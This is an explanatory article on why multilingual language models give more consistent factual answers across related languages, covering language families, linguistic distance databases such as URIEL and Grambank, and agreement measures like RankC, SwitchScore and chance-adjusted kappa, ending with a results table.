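# Language families and multilingual AI models: why a model's answers agree more between related languages

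## Language families, language distance and how a model learns many languages

A multilingual language model is a single program that reads and writes dozens or even hundreds of languages. Its answer to a question can depend on which language the question is in. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from. Several models correctly answered Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

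Newer models also give different answers in different languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 150 questions about prehistory, each asked in 42 languages. Neither model got any question right in all 42. One error in 42 is enough to fail that test, but on more than 120 of the questions each model was right in some languages and wrong in others. Consistency also varies widely between models. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9 percent of a set of political votes, while a Mistral model did so on 50 percent.

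Many researchers have reported that a model's answers match more often between related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian. It is harder to say whether the relationship itself causes the match or only correlates with something else that does. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) contains an early example of this difficulty. BLOOM-3b, a small open model from 2022, completed a factual sentence correctly in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, but not in Hungarian or Greek. On another sentence, it gave matching wrong answers in the same three languages. This grouping matches BLOOM's training text, which included English, Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek. Language family does not explain the grouping, because Greek is distantly related to both English and Spanish, while Vietnamese has no known connection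 to either. The alphabet does not explain it either, because Hungarian also uses Latin letters.

### Descent, structure, script and contact

A language family consists of all the languages known to descend from one ancestor. Historical linguists establish membership by finding regular sound correspondences across many basic words and grammatical endings, since a few similar words are not enough. English and Hindi both belong to the Indo-European family, and English *three* and Hindi *tīn* descend from the same word. But after several thousand years apart, the two languages have little visible in common. *Are the LLMs Capable of Maintaining at Least the Language Genus?* (Mitrović, Kletz and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences. English puts the verb between subject and object ("Maria reads the book"), while Hindi puts it last ("Maria the book reads"). English uses the Latin alphabet and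 Hindi uses Devanagari. English loanwords come mostly from Latin, and Hindi loanwords mostly from Persian and Arabic.

For that reason, Mitrović and colleagues sort languages by genus, a group of closely related languages within a family. For example, English, German and Swedish belong to the Germanic genus, and Hindi, Urdu and Nepali belong to the Indic genus. The languages in their test data belong to 21 families and 47 genera.

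Hindi and Urdu are about as close as two named languages get. Their speakers understand each other in ordinary conversation, and the grammar is nearly identical. Formal vocabulary differs more, because Hindi draws on Sanskrit and Urdu on Persian and Arabic. The two languages also look nothing alike on the page because they use different scripts, or writing systems. Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, which runs from right to left. People can change their script without changing how they speak, as Turkey did in 1928 when it moved from Arabic letters to Latin ones.

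Vietnamese and English, by contrast, share an alphabet but have no known family link. Vietnamese belongs to the Austroasiatic family, along with Khmer, while English is Indo-European. Vietnamese uses Latin letters because European missionaries devised a spelling for it in the seventeenth century. Unlike English, it has no verb endings and uses pitch to distinguish words. But both languages put the verb between the subject and the object, so they have some typological similarity, which means similarity in structure, whether or not languages are related.

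Korean and Japanese are much more alike in structure. Both put the verb at the end, mark a noun's role with a particle after it, and string suffixes onto the verb. Linguists have argued for more than a century over whether the two share an ancestor but have not demonstrated one, so reference works list them in separate families. Some of the resemblance may come from contact, in which speakers of different languages adopt each other's words and grammar. Korean and Japanese also each borrowed thousands of words from Chinese, which is not structurally close to either.

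AI researchers sometimes blur these distinctions. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models reject false statements, groups its results "by language family" into Germanic, Romance and Asian languages (Korean and Japanese). Germanic and Romance are two genera of one family, while the Asian group is defined by geography. An average over a geographic group may be informative in other ways, but it cannot be evidence about descent.

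### Where distances between languages come from

To test whether relatedness predicts agreement, researchers need a measure of the distance between two languages. They usually take information about descent from Glottolog, a catalogue that arranges the world's languages in family trees. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trace the path from the root of the family to each language and calculate the proportion of steps that the two paths share. Languages in different families share none. Qi and colleagues use a similar tree measure and give German and Polish a genetic similarity of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the pair scores 1 for geography.

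Blaschke and colleagues point out that language family trees are unevenly detailed. A large or well-studied family has more branching points drawn in than a small or neglected one, so two pairs of languages that separated equally long ago can get different scores.

For structure, the oldest large source still in wide use is the World Atlas of Language Structures, or WALS. It has 192 features, such as the order of subject, object and verb, and covers 2,660 languages, but as *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) notes, each language has values for only some of the features. Grambank, a newer database, has 195 grammatical features, most of them yes-or-no questions. A simple distance is then the share of answers that differ:

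distance(A, B) = features on which A and B differ ÷ features recorded for both

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) gives a distance by this measure of 0.21 between English and French and 0.48 between English and Chinese. Chinese differs from English, for instance, in having no inflectional endings and in requiring a classifier between a number and a noun.

Many AI researchers get their distances ready-made from URIEL, a collection from 2017, through its query tool lang2vec. URIEL combines WALS, Glottolog and several other sources into a vector for each language, a long row of numbers. Most entries are ones and zeros (does the object follow the verb? does the language belong to this group?), and the geographical part holds distances to 299 fixed points on the globe. The distance between two languages depends on the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

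D(u, v) = (2/π) · arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

Two identical vectors give 0, and two vectors with no ones in common give 1. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, found that URIEL and lang2vec documented different formulas. They tried the candidates and chose the angle because it reproduced more than 93 percent of the published structural distances.

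Their reconstruction also showed that URIEL handled missing data poorly. Of its 4,005 languages, 1,251 had no structural information, but URIEL still supplied distances for them. The published numbers fit best if URIEL had filled gaps in partly complete rows with zeros and entirely empty rows with ones. This would mean that it treated unknown features in partly complete rows as absent, and any two languages with no data as identical. Blaschke and colleagues avoided the ready-made distances because they found that lang2vec returned the maximum distance for some languages, whatever they were compared with.

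URIEL could be wrong even about well-documented languages. It put Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand each other easily, at a structural distance of 0.90 out of 1. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) corrected this to 0.00. It also added five databases, including Grambank, which raised the number of languages with real structural data from 2,724 to 4,366, and it no longer returns a distance when two languages have no recorded features in common. But 87 percent of the values are still missing.

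Users of URIEL+ can have an algorithm estimate missing features, but anyone studying relatedness should be careful with these estimates. A common method copies the missing value from similar languages, which are often relatives. Toossi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that predicted WALS values in URIEL cluster for this reason. The measure of structural similarity then partly duplicates relatedness, and no statistical method can separate the two afterwards. *Which Languages Transfer Best to Warlpiri?* (2026), a speech-recognition study, skips missing features instead of predicting them, to avoid such artificial patterns. Blaschke and colleagues also skip them, and drop any pair of languages for which fewer than half of the features are available.

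Leaving out languages with missing data also has a drawback. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) kept only languages with at least 70 percent of Grambank's features recorded, which left 24, not including Spanish or German.

Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modality Matching Matters* that the URIEL+ vectors flatten the family tree into a list of memberships, so German's tie to English carries the same weight as its far looser tie to Hindi. They also object to placing each language at a single point on the map, which puts English near London and Spanish near Madrid although most speakers of both live elsewhere. The structural features also overlap, because "subject-verb-object" and "subject-object-verb" are separate entries, so a single difference in word order counts more than once. They propose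 keeping the levels of the tree, spreading each language over the places where its speakers live, and merging features that go together. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) mentions that a small percentage of the entries are wrong, and that any such database has to fit living languages into a few fixed categories.

The distances are rough, though I would not call them useless. Their errors can coincide with a shortage of data, because poorly described languages often also have little text for training a model. The measures are also hard to separate. Across the languages that Blaschke and colleagues studied, descent correlated at 0.87 with similarity of basic vocabulary and at 0.56 with similarity of grammar in Grambank. Two measures of grammar, one from Grambank and one from lang2vec, correlated at only 0.61.

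### How one network learns many languages

Developers first collect a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, in the languages they want the model to handle. This text usually comes without translations, though some translated pages are included by accident and some developers add more on purpose.

Next, developers build a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the pieces that the model handles as single units. A common method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample stay split into several.

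A multilingual model normally has one vocabulary for all its languages, so several languages can share a token. English *information* and Spanish *información* start with the same letters and may well start with the same token. Hindi and Urdu have the same word for "book", *kitāb*, but Hindi writers spell it किताब and Urdu writers spell it کتاب, so the two spellings have no characters or tokens in common. A shared token can also have different meanings in different languages. For example, *con* means "with" in Spanish and "child" in Vietnamese.

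The network then trains on the tokens. It turns each one into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next token. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that control the arithmetic, to make the correct token more likely next time. This repeats many times, with the same weights used for every language. The network has no dictionary connecting *kitāb* with *book*, so any connection has to come from names and numerals that look the same in several languages, pages that mix languages, occasional translations in the text, and patterns similar enough for the same weights to handle.

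Languages do not contribute equally to a model's training data. Apertus-8B is an open model whose developers disclosed all of its training data. Mitrović and colleagues report that the data cover about 1,800 languages, with around 40 percent of the text in languages other than English. Even if those languages had equal shares, each would make up only roughly 0.02 percent of the total.

Researchers describe this inequality by resource level, the amount of training text that exists for a language. Aggarwal and colleagues class English, Chinese, French and Japanese as high-resource, Hindi, Russian, Arabic and Greek as medium, and Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili and Thai as low. Researchers have no agreed cut-offs for these levels. Mitrović and colleagues, for example, use Turkish as the higher-resource language in a comparison with Kazakh. Since few companies publish their training data,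 many studies estimate resource level indirectly; Harmsen and colleagues use the number of Wikipedia articles.

### Why answers might match

Several properties of a pair of languages could make a model's answers agree, and related languages tend to have more than one of them.

- Common descent. A network processes text and has no access to the history of a language, so descent can only act through what the languages inherited, such as words, endings and constructions. It gets its own entry because some of that inheritance may be missing from every database.
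- Similar grammar. If two languages build sentences in the same way, the same weights may process both. Korean and Japanese would gain from this, English and Hindi much less.
- Shared tokens. When a name has the same spelling in two languages, training on a sentence in one of them adjusts how the network handles that name in the other.
- Shared script. This makes shared tokens possible, and the two are easily confused. Hindi and Urdu are the telling pair here: they should agree poorly if script decides the matter, and very well if grammar or descent does.
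- Shared subject matter. Qi and colleagues reason that languages from the same part of the world are more likely to mention the same people and events. At the other extreme are the facts that Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, use in one of their tests, each with a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. Subject matter can also shift an answer without making it wrong. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, gives the example of a public figure with two nationalities, where the language of the question may affect which one the model names.
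- Plentiful data for both languages. A model that has learned a fact separately in English and in Vietnamese will give the same correct answer twice, even if nothing inside it connects the two languages.

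## How agreement between two languages is measured

Any simple count of matching answers includes some that match only because the model learned the same facts separately in each language. Measures of agreement differ in what they count as a match, and only some are designed to exclude matches expected from accuracy alone.

A hypothetical test can illustrate most measures of agreement. A model answers the same 100 four-option questions in Spanish and Portuguese, and gets 70 right in each language. It answers 60 questions correctly in both languages, 10 only in Spanish, 10 only in Portuguese, and 20 in neither. On 14 of those 20, it picks the same wrong option in both languages.

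### Counting matches

The most direct measure is exact agreement, the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in both languages, whether right or wrong. Here that is 60 + 14 out of 100, or 74 percent.

Some researchers count only correct answers:

overlap = questions right in both languages ÷ questions right in at least one

Dividing the 60 questions the model answers correctly in both languages by the 80 it answers correctly in at least one gives 75 percent. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard index. Qi and colleagues call it COverlap and trace it to a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues. Shared mistakes don't raise the score, even if a model confuses the same two cities in both Spanish and Portuguese. Jiang and colleagues had to score each pair of languages on a different set of questions because some questions existed in only some languages. Qi and colleagues built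 BMLAMA, a test with the same questions in every language, to make pairs comparable.

Papers use the name "cross-lingual consistency" (CLC) for different measures. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) uses it for an overlap of correct answers and credits that measure to Qi and colleagues, whose own CLC scores come from a different measure, RankC. A CLC of 40 percent can therefore mean different things in different papers.

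Both counts rise with accuracy. To see how much, assume that the model's errors in the two languages are independent: knowing whether it got a question right in Spanish says nothing about whether it will in Portuguese. Call the two accuracies a₁ and a₂. Both answers are right with probability a₁ · a₂. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and if the model picks evenly among the three wrong options, the two wrong answers coincide a third of the time. So:

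expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3

Two languages at 90 percent accuracy agree on 81 percent of questions by this formula, and two at 50 percent agree on 33 percent. The expected overlap is similar, at 82 and 33 percent. In both cases, the model shares no knowledge between the languages. German and Dutch, which both have plenty of training text, could therefore look much more closely connected than two related languages with little training text, just because the model is right more often in German and Dutch.

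### Agreement across many languages at once

A stricter test requires the same answer in several languages at once. *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models* (2023) takes seven languages, forms every combination of *s* of them, and counts how often all the answers in a combination match. The score depends heavily on *s*. If a model is 90 percent accurate in each language and its errors are independent, its answers agree on 73 percent of questions across three languages, 48 percent across seven, and about 1 percent across 42. A model could therefore be quite accurate in each of 42 languages even if, as in the test described earlier, there was no single question it got right in all of them.

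*MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge in Asian languages, found this sharp fall in practice and warns that strong agreement between pairs does not guarantee agreement across a larger group. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) reports both a "soft" score, the average agreement over pairs, and a "hard" score, the share of questions with the same answer in all eight languages tested. If the answers to every question matched in seven languages and differed in the eighth, 21 of the 28 pairs would agree, so the soft score would be 75 percent and the hard score zero.

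For questions about relatedness, the pairs are what matter. A unanimous score gives no information about which languages broke ranks.

### RankC: comparing whole rankings

Exact agreement uses only the model's top answer. Qi and colleagues wanted to use more of what the model computes. In their tests a question comes with a list of candidates, usually about ten (for "Steve Jobs worked for", the list includes Apple, Nintendo, the BBC and Berlin), and the model's probabilities put them in order. RankC compares the order in one language with the order in the other. For each depth *j*, P@j is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two lists have in common. The score for a question is a weighted average:

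score = Σ wⱼ · P@j, where wⱼ = e⁻ʲ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻² + … + e⁻ᴺ)

N is the number of candidates. The weights shrink by a factor of about 2.7 at each step down the list, so the top candidates largely determine the score. RankC averages these scores over all questions.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the measure with the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The weights for three candidates are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

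- At depth 1 the lists share their only candidate, so P@1 = 1.
- At depth 2 they share Italian but not the other, so P@2 = 1/2.
- At depth 3 they share everything, so P@3 = 1.

The score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The film is in English, so the model was wrong both times, but RankC does not measure correctness. If the Spanish list had begun with English and then Italian, the score would have dropped to 0.33.

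Two unrelated rankings still score above zero on RankC. If both lists are in random order, any candidate in the top *j* of one has a *j*-in-N chance of being in the top *j* of the other. The expected value of P@j is therefore j/N, and the expected RankC is Σ wⱼ · j/N. For ten candidates, the weighted average of *j* is 1.58, so the expected RankC is about 0.16. It is 0.31 for five candidates and 0.38 for four.

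Scores from different tests are hard to compare because the random level differs between tests. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average RankC for Qwen2.5-7B of 39 percent on BMLAMA and 66 percent on MMMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects. As a share of the distance from the random level to 100 percent, those scores are roughly 28 and 46 percent. The MMMLU score is still higher, but the gap is about a third smaller.

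The usual threshold for a high score is also based on a minimum that is too low. Qi and colleagues reason that if the top answers match on every question, RankC with ten candidates must be at least 63 percent, the weight of the first position, and they treat pairs around or above that as highly consistent. But a shared top answer also counts at depth 2, depth 3 and so on, which raises the minimum to about 79 percent, so a pair that scores 63 percent must have some top answers that differ.

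Qi and colleagues describe RankC as independent of accuracy, which is true in the sense that its formula doesn't use the correct answer. But higher accuracy can still raise RankC, because when the model ranks the right answer first in both languages, the two lists agree where the weight is greatest. With ten candidates, independent errors and the rest of each list in random order, two languages at 90 percent accuracy would have a RankC of about 0.69, and two at 50 percent about 0.29. The pair at 90 percent would exceed the 63 percent mark even with nothing shared between the languages. RankC does detect some consistency that overlap misses. In their own comparison, Qi and colleagues found seven high-consistency pairs that scored too low on COverlap because the model was weak in one of the languages.

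### SwitchScore: one direction at a time

The measures so far give the same number whichever language comes first. SwitchScore, which Mitrović and colleagues use to compare genera, has a direction. It starts from the questions that the model answers correctly in a source genus and asks how many it also answers correctly in a target genus:

SwitchScore(source → target) = questions right in both ÷ questions right in the source

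In the invented test, with single languages in place of genera, SwitchScore is 60 ÷ 70, or 86 percent. If correct answers in the two languages were independent, the share right in both would be a₁ · a₂, and dividing by a₁ would leave a₂, the accuracy in the target language. That baseline is 70 percent here, so only the 16 points above it need another explanation, such as knowledge carrying over from Spanish to Portuguese.

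Mitrović and colleagues found that their scores depended mainly on the target genus and much less on the source. For Llama-2-70B, switching from Javanese to Germanic kept accuracy high, but switching from Germanic to Javanese did not. Independent errors would produce both patterns.

Differences in accuracy could also produce a gap between related and unrelated languages. Suppose one genus has two languages at 90 percent accuracy and another has two at 30 percent, all with independent errors. If all correct source answers are pooled, 75 percent are also correct in the other language of the same genus, compared with 45 percent in a language of the other genus. Related languages have this 30-point advantage without any transfer between them because most of the correct source answers come from the more accurate genus, whose languages are also more accurate as targets. If each genus gets equal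 weight instead, both averages are 60 percent.

Mitrović and colleagues keep a question only if the model answers it correctly in at least one language of each genus under comparison, so that questions the model cannot answer do not distort the results. This filter raises the baseline for switches between genera. If the target genus has two languages and the model is right half the time in each, independently, a quarter of the questions drop out and accuracy on the rest rises from 50 to 67 percent. The filter therefore cannot explain an advantage for related languages, because it makes one harder to find.

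### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that subtracts the agreement due to accuracy. They wanted to know whether different models make the same mistakes. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, turned it on a single model answering in 20 languages. The measure is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or κₚ:

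κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement comes from the formula given earlier, with the 3 replaced by the number of wrong options. A κₚ of zero means the answers in the two languages agree as often as independent answers with the same accuracies would. A negative value means they agree less often than that. The maximum is 1.

In the invented test, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52. The observed agreement is 0.74, so κₚ = (0.74 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.46. The Spanish and Portuguese answers therefore show a little under half of the possible agreement above the level expected from accuracy alone.

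The term for matching wrong answers is sometimes left out. Goel and colleagues recommend omitting it when answers are free text, because two independent wrong answers then almost never coincide. Mishra and colleagues also omit it from one worked example in their appendix, even though the question has three fixed options, but include it in a second example. In the first example, the omission only raises κₚ from 0.43 to 0.45, because accuracy is high, at 83 percent. The omission matters much more for languages that a model barely knows. A model that guesses at random among four options in both languages should have a κₚ of zero, but it gets 0.20 without the term.

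Older chance-corrected statistics, such as Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa, use the same overall formula but estimate expected agreement from how often each option is chosen. If a model picks A, B, C and D equally often, they put chance agreement at 25 percent, regardless of the model's accuracy. The table shows what each measure gives for four-option questions when errors are independent and there is no excess agreement to detect.

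| Accuracy in the two languages | Exact agreement | Overlap | SwitchScore, into the second language | Kappa from option frequencies | κₚ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 82% | 90% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% and 50% | 47% | 47% | 50% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 30% and 30% | 25% | 18% | 30% | 0.00 | 0 |

The older kind of kappa, which doesn't correct for accuracy, is still useful when questions have no agreed right answer. Resck and colleagues study cultural questions of this kind, so they adapt Fleiss's kappa. They treat each unusable reply as its own category, so it never matches any other reply. If they discarded these replies, a model would look more consistent the more often it failed to answer properly.

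κₚ has weaknesses of its own. In its full form it uses the model's probabilities instead of its final choices, and observed agreement becomes the chance that two answers drawn at random from those probabilities would coincide. Mishra and colleagues give a three-option case in which the model's top answer is the same in both languages on every question, always with a probability of 0.50, but the runner-up differs. κₚ is −0.13. Even if the probabilities were identical in both languages, it would reach only 0.13, because two draws from a hesitant model often differ. A more confident model can therefore score higher without being any more consistent in what it tells users. Confidence also depends on the phrasing: *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that Gemma3-12B continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with probability 0.90, but the German equivalent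 with probability only 0.13. Fixed options reduce this problem, since the model has fewer ways to phrase the answer.

A harder problem is that questions differ in difficulty, which can raise κₚ. If half the questions on a test are easy, a model may always get them right in both Spanish and Portuguese. If it guesses among four options on the other half, knowing its Spanish answer to a given question doesn't help predict its Portuguese one. Accuracy in each language is then 62.5 percent, and so is observed agreement, but the formula gives an expected agreement of 44 percent, so κₚ is 0.33. Tempting wrong options can also raise κₚ. A positive κₚ is therefore weak evidence of shared knowledge by itself. Comparing several pairs of languages on the same questions is more informative, but a question about a regional politician may still be easy only in the languages spoken nearby.

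Diskind and colleagues deal with accuracy by sorting instead of subtracting. They put each pair of answers into one of three groups (both right, one right, both wrong) and measure consistency within each group. They then work out how consistent a new prompting method should be if it changed only the sizes of the groups:

expected consistency = Σ (old consistency in the group × new share of pairs in the group)

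Accuracy does not explain any gain above that. In their best-known comparison, which pools answers reached through many languages, the excess was 6 points. They were comparing methods, but the same sorting works for pairs of languages. Two right answers nearly always match and a right answer hardly ever matches a wrong one, so most of the information comes from questions where both answers are wrong. In the invented test, 14 of the 20 double mistakes match, or 70 percent, compared with 33 percent if guesses were spread evenly over the wrong options.

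### Consistent is not the same as correct

Resck and colleagues give two cases that show how consistency differs from accuracy. If a model is 60 percent accurate in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions, its answers match on only 20 percent of a four-option test, for a κₚ of −0.36. A model can also give the same wrong answer in both languages on every question, which gives it zero accuracy and perfect consistency.

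Qi, Wang and colleagues applied INCLINE, a method that adjusts a model's internal activations to bring languages closer together, to the open model Aya-Expanse-8B. On MMMLU, RankC rose by 26.5 points while accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing. The model was giving the same option letter almost every time.

A model that always picks B is a useful test of these measures. Its exact agreement is 100 percent, and its κₚ is 1 because its accuracy is only 25 percent and the formula's expected agreement is low. Resck and colleagues' kappa is sensibly set to zero in this case. SeaEval's AC3 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and consistency, and the always-B model scores 0.40, the same as a model with 40 percent on both. Shuffling the options differently in each language would reveal that the model always picks B, but no single score replaces reporting both accuracy and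 consistency.

Sometimes a model should answer the same question differently in different languages. Qi, Wang and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, where "yes" suits an English speaker and "no" a Japanese one. Resck and colleagues describe a different case, in which the model is told that the user is British. When the user asks an open question about literature, the model answers with Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They count this as an error because the user is the same. Agreement is therefore desirable only when the question specifies what the right answer depends on.

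### Translation errors

All of these measures rely on the question having the same meaning in both languages. If a translator chose the wrong sense of a word, the model may answer the Portuguese question correctly and still give a different answer in Spanish. Suppose a model would give matching answers on 80 percent of well-translated multiple-choice questions with four options. If a tenth of the questions are so garbled in one language that the model can only guess, measured agreement falls to 74.5 percent. Translation tends to be worst for languages with little text, so this drop can look like an effect of resource level or of distance from English. Translation errors can also raise agreement. If an ambiguous English word is mistranslated the same way in Spanish and Portuguese, the model may give the same wrong answer in both.

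Comparing long free-text answers adds a second translation step. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) translate each non-English answer into English, have a model split it into claims, and check what share of them the original English answer supports. They then check the English answer's claims against the translation and combine the two shares. Checking both ways matters because a short, vague answer might contain nothing that the English one contradicts. In their example about Mendel's laws, Llama-3 8B's English answer was 365 words long, while its Hindi answer was 85 words in translation.

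To find out how much error the procedure itself introduces, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. A perfect procedure would score 1. Russian and Spanish scored 0.94, Hindi 0.91, and Japanese and Tamil 0.86. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust, and the round trip does involve one more translation than their actual measurements. But the scores differ by up to 0.08 between languages, so if a study found Spanish answers 0.08 closer to English than Tamil ones, the gap could be due almost entirely to translation.

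## Do models give the same factual answers in related languages?

In most of the models that researchers have tested, factual answers match more often between related languages. The size of the difference depends on the measure, on who translated the questions and above all on the model. The evidence is observational. Researchers recorded the answers of finished models and could not vary a language's script or training data. The related languages in their samples often also shared a script and many tokens, and had plentiful training text, so these factors may explain some of the agreement.

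### Agreement rises as languages get closer

Qi and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2023, with models that are now several generations old. They used two sets of questions about simple facts, such as a country's capital or a person's employer. One set has about 6,800 questions in 17 languages, and the other has about 3,100 in 53. They tested three kinds of model. XLM-RoBERTa-large fills a gap in a sentence using the words on both sides, while mT5-large processes the whole sentence and then generates the missing words. BLOOM-3b, like current chatbots, only predicts what comes next.

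Consistency was low in all three models. On the 17-language set, the average RankC was 25 percent for BLOOM-3b and 32 percent for the other two, while random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16 percent.

Qi and colleagues correlated RankC with several kinds of language similarity to find out which pairs did better. A correlation of 0 means two quantities have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The table covers all 1,378 pairs of 53 languages. The second-to-last column uses vocabulary overlap in the test questions, and the last uses overlap in Flores-200, a separate collection of translated sentences.

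| Model | Family tree | Grammar | Geography | Sound system | Shared tokens, test questions | Shared tokens, Flores-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-3b | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| mT5-large | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation in consistency that the factor accounts for, which is 8 to 16 percent for the family tree and 37 to 55 percent for shared tokens. Similar sound systems, which should not matter for written text, made no difference. This is some evidence that the method does not find links everywhere.

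With only 17 languages, consistency correlated more strongly with the family tree, at 0.42 for XLM-RoBERTa-large and 0.50 for mT5-large, while grammatical similarity had no detectable link with consistency in either model. Qi and colleagues suspect that poor data on smaller languages obscured the pattern in the larger comparison. This is plausible because the lang2vec distances they used contain errors, but the 36 extra languages may also follow the pattern less closely.

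The p-values for some of these correlations are below 10⁻²⁰⁰, but they shouldn't be taken literally because the calculation treats the scores for different language pairs as independent. Each language takes part in 52 pairs, so one badly translated language can shift 52 scores at once.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Linguistic Connectivities Within Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in newer and larger models. They gave eight open models 5,632 four-option exam questions in each of 27 languages. The models included Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion. For Llama3-8B, the share of matching answers fell as the distance between languages grew, with a correlation of −0.51. They report the same pattern for the other seven models.

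Wang and colleagues took their language distances from eLinguistics, a website that compares the consonants in a short list of basic words. They call this genetic proximity, but it measures how similar the words are. Blaschke and colleagues found that common descent and similar basic vocabulary are closely linked. Wang and colleagues' correlation therefore does apply to related languages, but it cannot separate common ancestry from similar words. One illustration in their paper mislabels Bengali, an Indo-European language, as Dravidian, but this does not affect the correlation, which uses the numerical distances.

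Wang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same answer in all 27 languages. The highest rate was 15 percent, from Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the lowest was 2 percent, from a small reasoning model. A model that was 90 percent accurate in every language, with independent errors, would give the same answer in all 27 on only about 6 percent of questions, so 15 percent is more than accuracy alone would produce. The difference may arise because some questions are easy in every language, or because a model favours one option letter whatever the question. Favouring one letter could help explain why Llama3-8B had a higher rate than the much stronger Llama3-70B, which gave the same answer 12 percent of the time.

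All the questions in other languages were machine translations from English. To see whether this mattered, Wang and colleagues had three other AI models retranslate 1,000 of the questions and repeated the test on four of the eight models. The correlation stayed negative in all twelve combinations of model and translator, but its strength varied. For Llama3-8B it weakened from −0.51 to −0.35 with GPT-3.5's translations, so distance accounted for 12 percent of the variation instead of 26. Unanimous answers rose to 20 percent with the same translations. For Sailor-7B the correlation ranged from −0.29 to −0.41, depending on the translator. These differences qualify the researchers' conclusion that the choice of translator does not affect the findings.

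Wang and colleagues did not correct for accuracy, and relatedness and resource level are closely linked in their sample. They class the Germanic and Romance branches as high-resource, Balto-Slavic as medium, and Indo-Iranian and Dravidian as low. High accuracy therefore raises agreement between relatives such as Spanish and Italian, while low accuracy reduces it between relatives such as Malayalam and Kannada. The net effect could raise or lower the correlation.

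### How large is the gap between relatives and other languages?

Mitrović and colleagues measured SwitchScore, the share of questions answered correctly in one genus that the model also answers correctly in another. It comes closer than a correlation to showing how many points of agreement relatedness adds. They reused answers from MultiQ, a set of 200 simple questions in 137 languages that Holtermann and colleagues published in 2024, and added answers from Apertus-8B. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was right. The first column below gives the average score within a genus, and the second gives the average score when switching to other genera.

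| Model | Within the genus | To other genera | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.9% | 49.4% | 39.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 82.8% | 51.6% | 31.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 86.3% | 54.0% | 32.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.8% | 41.8% | 47.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83.6% | 47.7% | 35.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 84.1% | 42.0% | 42.1 |
| Apertus-8B | 90.4% | 60.6% | 29.8 |

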